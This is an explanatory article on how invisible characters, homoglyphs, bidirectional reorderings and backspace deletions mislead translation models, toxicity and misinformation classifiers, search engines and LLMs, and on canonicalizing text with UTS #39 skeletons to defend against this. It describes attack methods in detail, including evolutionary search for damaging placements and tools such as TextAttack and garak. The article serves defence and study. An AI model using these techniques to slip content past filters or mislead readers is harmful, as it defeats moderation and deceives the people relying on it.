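# Unicode canonicalization as a provable defense against look-alike and invisible characters

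## Why can a program read different text from what a person sees?

Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to almost every letter and symbol in use, lets many different sequences of numbers look the same on a screen. An attacker can therefore give a spam filter, a translation system or a language model a string that people read one way and the software processes another way. Unicode canonicalization defends against this with a canonicalizer, a deterministic function that converts every string to a standard form, so that all the variants it covers become the same string. If the canonicalizer runs before any model or filter, the output cannot depend on which of those variants the sender chose.

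### Code points, glyphs and scripts

Every Unicode character has a code point, a number that programmers write in hexadecimal after the prefix U+. The Latin letter a is U+0061. The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points. Version 17.0, released in September 2025, encodes 159,801 characters, according to the *Unicode 17.0 Release Announcement* (2025) from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard. Files and messages usually represent code points as bytes in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and three or four for characters with higher code points.

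A code point has no shape of its own. The shape on the screen is a glyph, which comes from a font. According to Boucher's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), software displays text by decoding the bytes into code points, looking each one up in the Unicode standard, carrying out any control characters, and drawing the glyph that the chosen font supplies. Characters and glyphs don't match one to one, because an Arabic letter takes a different glyph at the start, middle and end of a word, and several characters can share a glyph.

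Look-alike characters exist mainly because Unicode keeps scripts apart. A script is a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Arabic, and letters from different scripts have different code points even when they look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* gives the example of Latin o, Cyrillic o and Greek omicron, which look almost or exactly alike in most fonts. Whistler (2023) gives several reasons for the separation. Older encodings already stored Greek or Cyrillic letters next to a full Latin set, so a merged standard could not have exchanged data with them properly. Merging would also have broken the conversion between capitals and small letters. Latin H, Greek eta and Cyrillic en look the same as capitals, but their small forms are h, η and н. The mobile-phone encoding GSM 03.38 did merge capital Greek letters with their Latin look-alikes, and it had no small Greek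 letters.

Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same. The Unicode Consortium records many of them in a data file, confusables.txt, and a homoglyph in that file is a listed confusable. Some homoglyphs may be missing from every list.

Unicode contains some duplicates within a single script. It includes characters from earlier standards, such as full-width Latin letters from East Asian encodings and separate code points for the positional shapes of Arabic letters, so that text can be converted back and forth without loss. Accented letters often have two spellings. For example, Ü can be the single code point U+00DC or a plain U followed by a combining diaeresis. Unicode defines four normalization forms (NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD), which are standard ways of rewriting equivalent sequences as the same sequence.

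Other code points normally draw nothing. Some are format characters, which affect the text around them. Sixty-five are control codes, such as backspace and carriage return, that Unicode kept for compatibility with older standards. Bidirectional controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Unicode stores text in logical order, roughly the order of typing, and display software works out the visual order from each character's default direction. Where English and Hebrew mix, the defaults occasionally give the wrong order, and a writer can insert a control to correct it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 code points in the control and format categories had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file.

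### Four kinds of change

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) turned these features into a general attack on language software and sorted the changes into four kinds. An invisible insertion places any number of characters that display nothing between or inside words. A homoglyph substitution replaces a letter with a look-alike, often from another script. A reordering stores the characters in one order and adds bidirectional controls that make them display in another. A deletion adds a visible character and then a control such as backspace, which removes that character from the display but not from the stored string. The examples below follow Boucher's.

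| Kind of change | On the screen | In storage |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible insertion | fool | f, o, U+200B (zero-width space), o, l |
| Homoglyph substitution | paypal | p, U+0430 (Cyrillic a), y, p, U+0430, l |
| Reordering | 1234 | U+202E (right-to-left override), 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Deletion | are | a, k, U+0008 (backspace), r, e |

A carriage return can hide a whole phrase because it sends the display back to the start of the line. If a string holds "Hello", a carriage return and "Goodbye World", the reader sees only "Goodbye World".

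### What reaches the tokenizer

Display software and language software start from the same stored string, but only display software uses a font. Language software passes the string to a tokenizer, which splits it into the units a language model processes. Early systems kept a dictionary of whole words and replaced anything else with an unknown token, a placeholder with no meaning of its own. Many later systems use methods such as byte pair encoding and WordPiece, which build words from common fragments and so can represent words missing from the training data.

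A zero-width space inside "technology" splits the word into "te" and "chnology", separated by a character the tokenizer may not recognise. In one of Boucher's examples, this split produces the non-word "chnologie" in a French translation. Between words, the same character adds an unknown token to an otherwise normal sentence. A Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word produces a spelling that may not be in the vocabulary, in which case an unknown token replaces the word. If the spelling is in the vocabulary, the model relies on what it learned from a few rare cases.

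With reordering, every visible character is genuine, but the tokenizer receives the characters in stored order, not the order shown on screen. In Boucher's example, the sentence "Send money to account 1234" has its account number stored as 4321, and the French translation tells the reader to pay account 4321. Language systems commonly discard a lone bidirectional control, so the French sentence shows no sign of the change. With a deletion, the tokenizer also receives the extra letter and the backspace that hides it, so "are" arrives as "ak", a control code and "re".

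Many current language models use tokenizers that work on bytes, or fall back on bytes for rare characters, and so have little need for an unknown token. *Out of Sight* (2026) notes that subword, byte-level and byte-fallback tokenizers can all convert invisible characters into token numbers. A zero-width space takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a purely byte-level tokenizer gives the model three extra tokens for a character nobody can see.

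### When a change counts as imperceptible

Under the definition in Boucher's thesis, which Boucher and colleagues also use, a change to a string's encoding is imperceptible if a standards-compliant rendering engine draws the string exactly as before, or if the average reader, using common fonts, would not notice the difference. Boucher adds that a computer-vision model, or a limit on the pixel difference between the two renderings, could replace the reader.

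Whether a character is invisible or looks like another depends on the font and the platform. A font designer can draw a visible mark for a character meant to be invisible in Unicode, and two letters that match in one font may look clearly different in another. Boucher used one font, GNU Unifont, as the reference for his own work. When a font lacks a character, such as a letter of the ancient Greek script Linear B, most systems draw a box or a question mark in its place, so the character is usually not invisible. Reorderings depend on how a program implements Unicode's bidirectional algorithm rather than on the font, and implementations sometimes differ over particular control sequences.

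Boucher's thesis calls deletions generally platform-independent, but *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the website that accompanies the 2021 paper, describes them as platform-dependent and gives Python's print function as a setting where they work. The website's description is safer to rely on, because a backspace hides a letter only where the display software carries it out. Boucher also acknowledges that most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker generally has to submit the raw string directly.

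Invisible characters and homoglyphs survive transmission better. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that messages altered with either kind of character arrived intact over both SMS and its newer counterpart RCS, and rendered identically on Android and iOS. This is good evidence for phones, but not much evidence for terminals, code editors or older software, where some of these characters are noticeable.

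A canonicalizer works only on code points and has no access to the reader's font or screen. The strings it merges can therefore only approximate those that a given reader would see as the same.

### Spam and look-alike domain names

People exploited look-alike characters long before language models existed. The earliest case that Boucher found dates from July 2000, when scammers used the domain paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, to collect passwords for paypal.com. Both letters belong to ASCII, the old 128-character set, so the trick didn't require Unicode. For this reason, an early revision of the Unicode Consortium's report on security described the newer forms of visual spoofing as "a matter of degree and not kind", but noted that Unicode, which then had more than 107,000 characters, offered far more opportunities than ASCII.

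Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, in *The Homograph Attack*, demonstrated the Unicode version in February 2002 by legally registering a copy of microsoft.com that contained Russian letters. Most browsers now show such names in Punycode, an ASCII-only spelling, so the version of paypal with two Cyrillic letters appears as xn--pypl-53dc. The Consortium's security standard, UTS #39, grew out of the same problem. It was meant to catch spoofed identifiers such as domain names, as *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) notes. It supplies the list of confusables and a procedure that reduces a string to a skeleton, so software can test whether two strings look alike by comparing their skeletons. People began applying these tools to whole paragraphs of ordinary writing later.

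*Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts how, in late 2018, the security firm Avanan discovered phishing messages that got past Microsoft's Office 365 protections by hiding invisible zero-width characters inside malicious links. The same year, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters found in sextortion scams. According to Boucher, engineers who built spam filters knew these tricks but did not regard them as a primary concern. He argues that the stakes rose when language software took over work such as translation, copyright enforcement and hate-speech filtering, where capable people have strong reasons to cheat the system.

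### Observed and certified robustness

Engineers usually judge a defence by attacking it and counting the failures. This measures observed robustness, meaning that the system withstood the attacks somebody tried, so its value depends on how hard they tried. Boucher and colleagues searched for damaging strings with differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate changes, combines them at random and retains the most harmful. They used a pool of 32 and at most ten rounds. Boucher calls the results a lower bound because a longer search would probably find worse strings, so a system that withstood this test might still fail a longer one.

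Certified robustness is a proof that a system's output stays the same under every change in a stated set. If f is the system, x is a text and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x, the certificate states that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x). The certificate does not show that the output is correct. If a certified filter wrongly lets the original message through, it also lets through every altered version in S(x), so clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered text) must be measured separately.

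Testing cannot prove a statement of this form for invisible insertions, because an attacker can always insert one more character. Reordering alone can produce many variants. Boucher describes an algorithm that nests bidirectional controls to generate 2ⁿ⁻¹ orderings of an n-character string, or 512 for ten characters.

Certificates for image classifiers usually assume a perturbation budget, a cap on how much the attacker may change. The cap makes sense for images because large changes become visible. Changes to a text's encoding stay hidden however many there are, so Boucher describes the budget as effectively "free" to the attacker. A useful certificate for text therefore has to hold for any number of changes, because an attacker could get around one that covered only three insertions by making a fourth.

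## How much do these changes mislead text systems?

In 2021, a few hidden changes to a text could ruin its machine translation or get an insult past a toxicity filter. The strongest language models tested since then handle altered text much better, but smaller models and specialised classifiers still fail on it, sometimes almost completely.

Boucher and colleagues published the founding study, *Bad Characters*, in 2021. A few months earlier, *Fall of Giants* had identified 24 harmful zero-width characters and tried the attack on commercial text services. Boucher and colleagues went further by testing all four kinds of change on five language tasks and measuring how the damage grew with each added change.

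### The 2021 experiments

The attacks targeted five open models and three commercial services. In these black-box attacks, the attacker could send any number of texts and see the output, but had no access to the model's internals.

| Task | System | Texts | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 | Quality fell as changes were added |
| Toxicity detection | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
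| Entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | Facebook's RoBERTa model | 500 untargeted, 100 targeted | Attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases |
| Entity recognition (finding names in text) | A BERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | Attacker's chosen label in up to 90.2% |
| Sentiment analysis | A DistilBERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | Attacker's chosen label in up to 79.2% |
| Translation | Google Translate and Microsoft Azure | 20 | Quality fell on both |
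| Toxicity detection | Google's Perspective API | 50 | Detection fell |

Each test ran with perturbation budgets from zero to five. One unit of budget allowed one invisible character, one homoglyph, one extra letter with its backspace, or one swap of neighbouring characters. A swap takes ten control characters, so it adds far more to the stored text than any of the other changes. The homoglyphs came from a Unicode list of characters that are meant to look identical, and the invisible characters were the zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner.

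For each text, the evolutionary search (32 candidates, at most ten rounds) tried different positions for the changes, which took a few hundred queries. In an untargeted attack, it kept the candidates whose output differed most from the original, measured in single-character edits. In a targeted attack, it kept those whose output came closest to an answer the attacker had chosen in advance. The search took 18 seconds on average against the IBM classifier and 432 seconds against the translation model, so one attacker with ordinary hardware could alter a large number of messages in a day.

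Boucher and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one and gives 100 for an exact match. The translation of "And I think about my father" scored 100 when the sentence was unaltered. Adding one zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about" cut the score to 19.3. The model apparently read the rest of the word as the French *bout*, meaning "end", because its translation means roughly that it is the end of the road for the father. With five invisible characters, the score was 0.9 and the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated dozens of times.

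In the toxicity tests, the classifier rated an insulting sentence 96.8% likely to be toxic, but only 8.2% likely after the attacker added a few letters and the backspaces that hide them. On entailment, targeted attacks at a budget of five succeeded almost as often when the attacker saw only the chosen label (79.6%) as when the attacker also saw the probabilities (80.0%).

Each targeted percentage is the highest success rate among the four kinds of change, at the largest budget. The attacker aimed at each of the entailment model's three possible labels in turn, so about 33% of attacks would succeed with no change to the text. The entity recognition test was lenient because it counted a success whenever at least one token in the output received the target label. The effect is still large after allowing for these factors, and in the untargeted entailment test, accuracy fell sharply with a single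 change.

Boucher and colleagues also searched for texts that slow a model down, and report that processing took at least twice as long. Reorderings slowed processing the most, as their length would suggest. With a budget of ten, hidden changes succeeded about as often as five older attacks that make visible edits, such as misspellings and synonyms. A reader could notice the visible edits, which limits how many an attacker can make.

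### Commercial services and the exception for invisible characters

The tests on commercial services were small because each query cost money. Boucher and colleagues used 20 sentences and at most three rounds of search for Google Translate and Azure, and 50 sentences for Perspective. Samples this small can show that the services were vulnerable, but they give only a rough idea of how often an attack would succeed. Altered texts made for Google also damaged Azure's translations, and vice versa, so an attacker could prepare a text on one service and use it against another without sending the second any test queries.

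Google Translate correctly turned "paypal" into "PayPal" when translating into Russian. After one a was replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, the system returned the Russian word for "father".

Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM toxicity classifier, the entity recogniser or the sentiment model. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to cope with such characters from their training data, or that the tokenizers may ignore them. They consider the second explanation more likely for the IBM classifier. If the tokenizers do ignore these characters, they were already performing a limited form of canonicalization before the text reached the model.

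That didn't protect the same models from the other changes, which also alter the visible letters a tokenizer receives or their order. Boucher and colleagues call homoglyphs perhaps the hardest of the four to defend against, even with the one general defence they tested, which turns the text into an image and reads it back.

### Search engines

Search engines match the characters in a query against the characters in their index, so a hidden change can keep a query from matching the pages it should find. Before Boucher and colleagues told Google about the problem, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners in it returned none.

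Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, studied how someone could deliberately use hidden changes to text to manipulate search results. In their example, an attacker promoting an unproven drug builds several websites that praise it and puts the same hidden change into its name on every page. Once search engines have indexed the sites, the attacker advertises the drug on social media under the altered name. Anyone who copies that name into a search box finds only the attacker's pages, and may conclude that everyone online agrees the drug is good. People who type the name get normal results, so the attack affects only those who copy and paste it or click a search link.

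To test it, they put a copy of Simple Wikipedia online with eight versions of each article, one unaltered and seven each with a different change applied throughout. They measured how often an ordinary query failed to find an altered page, which they call hiding, and how often an altered query found the matching altered page, which they call surfacing. In a third test, they made one to nine changes at random places in 100 questions, searched the open web with them, and counted the share of normal results that disappeared. They ran a similar comparison on two chatbots that cite web pages, Microsoft's Bing chatbot with GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The table gives the increase over unaltered text.

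| Measure | Zero-width space | Zero-width joiner | Homoglyphs | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: altered pages hidden | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Bing: altered pages hidden | 98% | 98% | 98% | 77% |
| Google: normal results lost, nine changes | 68% | 2% | 77% | 99% |
| Bing: normal results lost, nine changes | 87% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Bing chatbot: normal sources lost | 23% | 27% | 93% | 100% |
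| Bard: normal sources lost | 37% | 23% | 100% | 100% |

In the 2023 study, the zero-width joiner barely affected Google's results, although the same character had emptied them in the 2021 test. A fix after the disclosure would explain the change, but the study shows only that some protection was in place. That protection covered the joiner and largely the non-joiner, but not the zero-width space. Blocking characters one at a time usually has this weakness, because an attacker can switch to a character that isn't blocked.

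Results were less uniform for how often a title brought up its matching page. On Google, titles with homoglyphs and reorderings did this 58% and 59% more reliably than ordinary titles. Part of that gap arose because Google seems to have treated the unaltered pages and those with joiners as duplicates and shown only one of them, which lowered the result for ordinary titles. On Bing, reordered titles brought up their pages about as often as ordinary titles did, and most other changes did somewhat worse.

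The Google and Bing tests used only 100 articles. After a year of trying, Google had still not indexed all of them, and Bing had indexed fewer than Google. The wiki pages had a change at every character, which is much denser than in the 2021 attacks on language models, and the random homoglyphs sometimes looked odd. The team also indexed all 224,219 articles on their own machine with Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, where every kind of change hid 99% of the altered pages.

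The changes also affected software that works alongside search. Given altered text, three summarizers trained on news articles produced summaries whose BLEU overlap with their summaries of the clean text was under 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a manual test with 50 famous quotations, Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed all 50 after each kind of change tried.

### Look-alikes against misinformation classifiers

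A 2024 contest is a better test of homoglyphs because the attackers did not set the rules. The CheckThat! lab, part of the CLEF evaluation conference, asked teams to change the verdicts of misinformation classifiers while altering each text as little as possible. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, used only homoglyphs. Their program hid one word at a time to find which words most affected the classifier, then replaced letters in those words with look-alikes, trying up to 50 versions of each word. It stopped when the verdict changed or no words were left.

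Against a BERT classifier, the attack changed the verdict on 91% of texts about COVID-19 misinformation, 90% for news bias, 73% for fact-checking, 47% for propaganda and 37% for rumours. Roadhouse and colleagues suggest that longer texts are harder to attack because they need more edits. The news-bias result doesn't fit that explanation well, since those texts were by far the longest, averaging 605 words. A version of the attack that changed only letters at the beginning and end of words did worse in all five categories.

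The entry came fifth of six teams on the contest's automatic score, which combines success with measures of how well the text and its meaning are preserved. When people judged the altered texts, it came second for preserving meaning. Part of the gap probably arises because the automatic score uses BLEURT, a neural model that estimates similarity of meaning. BLEURT processes code points, so a homoglyph that no person notices can still lower the rating. Synonyms suggested by the language model Llama 3 changed more verdicts on propaganda (79%) and fact-checking (87%), but any reader can see those edits.

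The team first built its own dictionary of look-alikes but found that it had too little variety, so it switched to a public software library. A defence that covers only the best-known look-alikes would likewise miss many others.

### Public tools

Anyone can repeat much of this work. The website of Boucher and colleagues has a generator that adds hidden changes to a text and a detector that looks for them. TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models, includes the 2021 attack as a recipe with the same search settings. The recipe can be run against translation, classification or entity recognition systems. garak, a scanner for weaknesses in language models, tests whether any of the four kinds of change weakens a model's refusals.

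By default, both tools allow only one change per text, and TextAttack uses only homoglyphs. A model that passes at these settings has been tested against a much weaker attack than the one in the original experiments, which allowed up to five changes per text.

### Have newer language models caught up?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which tested a way to stop cheating in online exams. The method places invisible characters after every visible character of a question, so that a student can read it normally but a chatbot receives garbled text. The inserted characters are variation selectors, a set of 256 that normally choose between shapes of the character before them. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with one and with three selectors after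 each character.

| Model | Unaltered | One per character | Three per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 94.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

In this test, a 200-character question contains 200 to 600 hidden characters, whereas the main invisible-character attacks of 2021 added at most five. DeepSeek-Reasoner did remarkably well given that many hidden characters. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, and the Llama models did very poorly.

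The experiments also separate two effects of hidden characters, which break words into single letters and add meaningless tokens between them. When Zhuo and colleagues fed models clean text one letter at a time, Qwen3-32B still scored 93.0%, against 95.6% with normal tokens, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Broken words, which did much of the harm in the 2021 translation tests, are therefore a minor problem for larger models. The added tokens do more harm, and their effect grows with the length of the text. When the researchers put harmless background text in front of each problem, accuracy on unaltered text stayed the same, but Qwen3-30B's accuracy on altered text fell from 57.5% to 22.3% with the longest addition. Documents and long e-mails may therefore be more vulnerable than these short questions.

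Qwen3-30B did not reliably clean up the text itself. With reasoning mode off, it tried to write out a clean copy of the question, unprompted, in 67.3% of its answers, but two-thirds of those copies contained mistakes or omissions. In reasoning mode, an instruction to remove the noise raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8% with one variation selector per character, but only from 2.2% to 3.0% with three. A program can delete variation selectors at any density without having to guess what the question said.

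A model that reads most look-alike characters correctly is still exposed to an attacker who first tests which ones it misses. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alikes and read them as the original character. Its method was to ask the models about individual look-alikes and keep the ones they failed to recognise. One was a version of the digit 7 that Gemini could not identify, although people read it easily.

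Results for content moderation are mixed. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested models on Chinese text in which characters were split into their component parts or replaced with characters from other scripts. GPT-5.5 scored 67.8% on the original text and between 52.2% and 61.8% on text with split characters, depending on the test condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 55.4% to between 40.1% and 51.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.5% on all three versions with split characters. This is a looser test than the 2021 one because readers can see that a character has been split, and scores were low even on unaltered text. Still, the results suggest that large models from different developers vary considerably in their resistance.

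Smaller classifiers, which many systems still use for filtering, have not improved in the same way. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, the same kind of model that Boucher and colleagues attacked for entailment. With 5% of the characters replaced by homoglyphs, the detector missed 13% of the machine-written texts. It missed 41% when 20% of the characters were replaced, and the same share at 30%.

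None of these recent tests repeats the 2021 experiments on a current large model, searching for the most damaging places to make a few changes. They cover reading, reasoning and classification but not translation, where the early damage was striking. So the effect has clearly shrunk for large models given random noise, but there is much less evidence about a determined attacker who can make only a few changes.

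*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a detector that judges a text by how probable its words are. After zero-width characters were inserted, it wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts as machine-generated. When the characters were removed first, the rate was 1.0%. The paper concludes that a damage figure measured on uncleaned text mostly reflects the lack of cleaning and reveals little about the detector's quality. The same reasoning applies to the 2021 figures, most of which describe models that received the altered text uncleaned.

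## What does a canonicalizer do, step by step?

A canonicalizer that covers all four kinds of hidden change performs five operations on the stored string. It carries out deletions, works out the display order, removes invisible characters, applies a normalization form and replaces each set of look-alikes with one chosen character. Deletions and display order come first because both depend on control characters, and a program that strips those characters too early can't apply their effects.

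| Operation | Unicode rule or data file | Stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out deletions | None | a, k, U+0008, r, e | are |
| Work out display order | Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm (UAX #9) | U+202E, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1234 |
| Remove invisible characters | The property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point | f, o, U+200B, o, l | fool |
| Normalize | Unicode Normalization Forms (UAX #15) | U, U+0308 | Ü |
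| Map look-alikes | confusables.txt (UTS #39) | p, U+0430, y, p, U+0430, l | paypal |

The Unicode Consortium's security standard, UTS #39, applies the last four operations in sequence to compute a skeleton. This makes the skeleton the closest thing Unicode has to a complete canonicalizer, although the Consortium designed it for a narrower purpose.

### Deletions

The simplest way to handle backspaces (U+0008) is to read the string from left to right, copy each character to the output, and remove the last copied character at each backspace. Given a, k, backspace, r, e, the program copies a and k, removes the k, and copies r and e, producing "are". A program that only strips the backspace produces "akre", which still contains the attacker's k.

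A carriage return needs more work, because it moves the cursor to the start of the line without erasing anything. The program has to track its position in the line and overwrite from there. If "Goodbye World" comes before the carriage return and "Hello" comes after it, a terminal shows "Helloye World". Windows ends lines with a carriage return and a line feed, so the program must keep that pair unchanged.

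UTS #39 has no step for handling these control codes. Its skeleton procedure keeps both a backspace and the letter it hides. The current version, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), lists control codes other than white space among the characters to keep out of identifiers such as domain names and usernames. Display programs also vary in how they treat these codes, so a system with no legitimate use for backspaces may do better to reject text containing them than to guess what the reader saw.

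### Invisible characters

Unicode gives the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point to characters that software should normally leave invisible. These include the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, variation selectors, tag characters and the bidirectional controls. The property also covers some code points that Unicode has reserved but not yet assigned.

Removing every character with this property is safer than keeping a private list of bad characters. In 2023, Google's search engine handled the zero-width joiner but not the zero-width space, and a filter based on the property would have removed both. The filter would not remove a backspace, which lacks the property. It would, however, remove joining controls that Persian and some other languages need for correct spelling, so a multilingual system needs exceptions.

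### The four normalization forms

Normalization handles sequences that Unicode defines as equivalent. Canonically equivalent sequences are two spellings of the same character, such as Ü and a plain U followed by a combining diaeresis. Compatible sequences represent the same letter or digit in a different style or layout, such as full-width and ordinary Latin letters. The forms NFC and NFD handle only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD handle both kinds. The final letter shows whether the result is composed (C) or decomposed (D).

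- NFD splits Ü (U+00DC) into U+0055 and U+0308.
- NFC joins U+0055 and U+0308 into U+00DC.
- NFKD splits the ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) into the letters f and i.
- NFKC turns a full-width U (U+FF35) followed by U+0308 into an ordinary Ü (U+00DC).

The difference between the forms is easiest to see when all four process the same input.

| Stored | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U+00DC (Ü) | U+00DC | U+0055 U+0308 | U+00DC | U+0055 U+0308 |
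| U+FF35 U+0308 (full-width U, diaeresis) | unchanged | unchanged | U+00DC | U+0055 U+0308 |
| U+212A (Kelvin sign) | U+004B (K) | U+004B | U+004B | U+004B |
| U+200B (zero-width space) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| U+0430 (Cyrillic a) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Normalization also puts combining marks in a fixed order, so a letter with two accents has one spelling whichever accent the writer typed first. This order is easy to get wrong. For example, the confusables.txt entry for ≑, an equals sign with dots above and below, listed the upper dot first, although NFD puts the lower dot first. Scherer and Hadley (2026) report a correction to the entry in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations*.

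None of the four normalization forms turns Cyrillic a (U+0430) into Latin a, because they all use decomposition mappings in the Unicode Character Database and U+0430 has none. Unicode defines the two as separate letters. Normalization merges look-alikes only where Unicode defines them as equivalent. For example, the Kelvin sign becomes K, and the Greek question mark (U+037E) becomes a semicolon.

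NFKC can also change what a text means. It converts superscript digits to ordinary ones, so 10² becomes 102. A canonicalizer that handles mathematics or chemistry may need to exempt superscripts and then deal with them in some other way.

### The skeleton

Look-alikes across scripts need a separate table, confusables.txt. Each line gives a source character and its prototype, the character or sequence that stands for everything that looks like it. For example, the line for the Cyrillic letter с is "0441 ; 0063 ; MA", where 0063 is Latin c and MA is an obsolete label that the Consortium keeps for old software. A prototype can have more than one character, as with the ligature œ, whose prototype is "oe". A character with no line of its own is its own prototype.

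The Consortium built the table from several sources. Two contributors ran programs over large numbers of fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and volunteers, including native speakers of various languages, submitted lists. The Consortium dropped pairs that were always distinct at common sizes, then made the relation transitive, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, X and Z also count as alike. The Coptic letter ⲥ is matched to Latin c this way, through a Greek form of sigma. Transitivity produces some odd pairs, but it lets software compare two strings by computing one skeleton for each.

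Revision 34 of UTS #39, dated 27 August 2026 and written for Unicode 18.0, defines the core procedure, internalSkeleton, in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The previous revision, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), has the same four steps. Because the first step applies NFD, the table needs no line for a character that NFD already rewrites, such as the Kelvin sign. Scherer and Hadley report that the Consortium found many such lines in the table, most of them for Chinese characters, and that removing them does not change the results. The fourth step is necessary because a prototype can introduce combining marks in a different order from the one NFD requires.

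The first worked example is the text "funding paypal", with a zero-width space inside "funding" and a Cyrillic letter in place of each "a" in "paypal". The table omits the ordinary space between the words, which doesn't change.

| Stage | "funding" | "paypal" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0066 0075 006E **200B** 0064 0069 006E 0067 | 0070 **0430** 0079 0070 **0430** 006C |
| After NFD | unchanged | unchanged |
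| After removing ignorable characters | 0066 0075 006E 0064 0069 006E 0067 | unchanged |
| After replacing by prototypes | unchanged | 0070 **0061** 0079 0070 **0061** 006C |
| After the second NFD | unchanged | unchanged |

The result matches the skeleton of "funding paypal" typed on an English keyboard, so the two strings count as confusable. Each change needed its own step. Removing invisible characters alone would have left the Cyrillic letters, and NFKC alone would have changed nothing.

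### The bidirectional version

internalSkeleton reads characters in stored order, so it cannot detect a reordering. UTS #39 therefore defines a second function, bidiSkeleton, which first arranges the characters as a screen would show them. Its inputs are the string and a paragraph direction, which can be left to right, right to left, or whatever the text itself implies.

The bidiSkeleton function applies the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm to put the characters in display order. Reversing a run of text puts combining marks in front of their base letters, so the function moves them back behind. Next it replaces mirrored characters. For example, a "greater than" sign in right-to-left text points the other way on screen, so the function substitutes a "less than" sign. Finally, it runs internalSkeleton on the result. In the current standard, "skeleton" alone means bidiSkeleton with the direction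 set to left to right.

In the second worked example, the reader sees the account number 1234, but the string holds U+202E, the right-to-left override, followed by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The bidirectional algorithm gives every character a level, even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text, then reverses the runs at odd levels. Digits normally run from left to right, but the override makes them behave like right-to-left letters.

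| Stage | Code points, in order |
|---|---|
| Stored | 202E 0034 0033 0032 0031 |
| Levels in a left-to-right paragraph | the four digits all get level 1 |
| After reversing the level 1 run and dropping the control | 0031 0032 0033 0034 |
| After internalSkeleton | 006C 0032 0033 0034 |

A filter that only deletes invisible characters removes U+202E and passes on 4321, which is still the wrong account number, as in Boucher's translation example. NFKC also fails, because it leaves all five code points unchanged. To recover 1234, the canonicalizer has to compute the display order before it deletes U+202E.

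The override applies until a closing control, U+202C, or the end of the paragraph, so a canonicalizer has to process whole paragraphs. If a long text is split between the override and the digits, the second piece looks like an ordinary 4321.

UTS #39 also offers a shortcut that avoids the extra time needed to run the bidirectional algorithm. If the direction is left to right and the string has no characters from the classes R and AL (Hebrew, Arabic and other right-to-left letters), an implementer may skip the reordering and use internalSkeleton alone. Taken literally, this rule gives the wrong answer for the account number, which contains only digits and an override. Neither belongs to those classes, so the shortcut yields a skeleton based on 4321. An implementer who wants to catch this attack should take the shortcut only when the string also has no bidirectional controls.

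Display order also reverses genuine right-to-left text, so a Hebrew word comes out with its last letter first. This does no harm when software compares two skeletons, but a model trained on ordinary Hebrew would receive every Hebrew word backwards. Running the function twice can also give a different result from running it once, because the second run reverses the word again. The 2025 revision stated that the skeleton of a skeleton is the skeleton itself, but the 2026 revision makes that claim only for internalSkeleton, which does no reordering.

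### Why a skeleton is a poor input for a model

The last row of the account-number table begins with 006C, a small letter l, because the look-alike table maps the digit 1 to l. It also maps the digit 0 to capital O, capital I to l, and m to the two letters rn. So even without tampering, the sentence "Send money to account 1234" has the skeleton "Send rnoney to account l234".

These replacements make sense for comparing strings. A reader can mistake "rnicrosoft" for "microsoft", and a domain registry needs both names to have the same skeleton. Each line of the table replaces one character with a character or sequence, so it can expand m into rn but cannot contract rn into m. Replacing in either direction would work for comparison, as long as both strings go through the same procedure.

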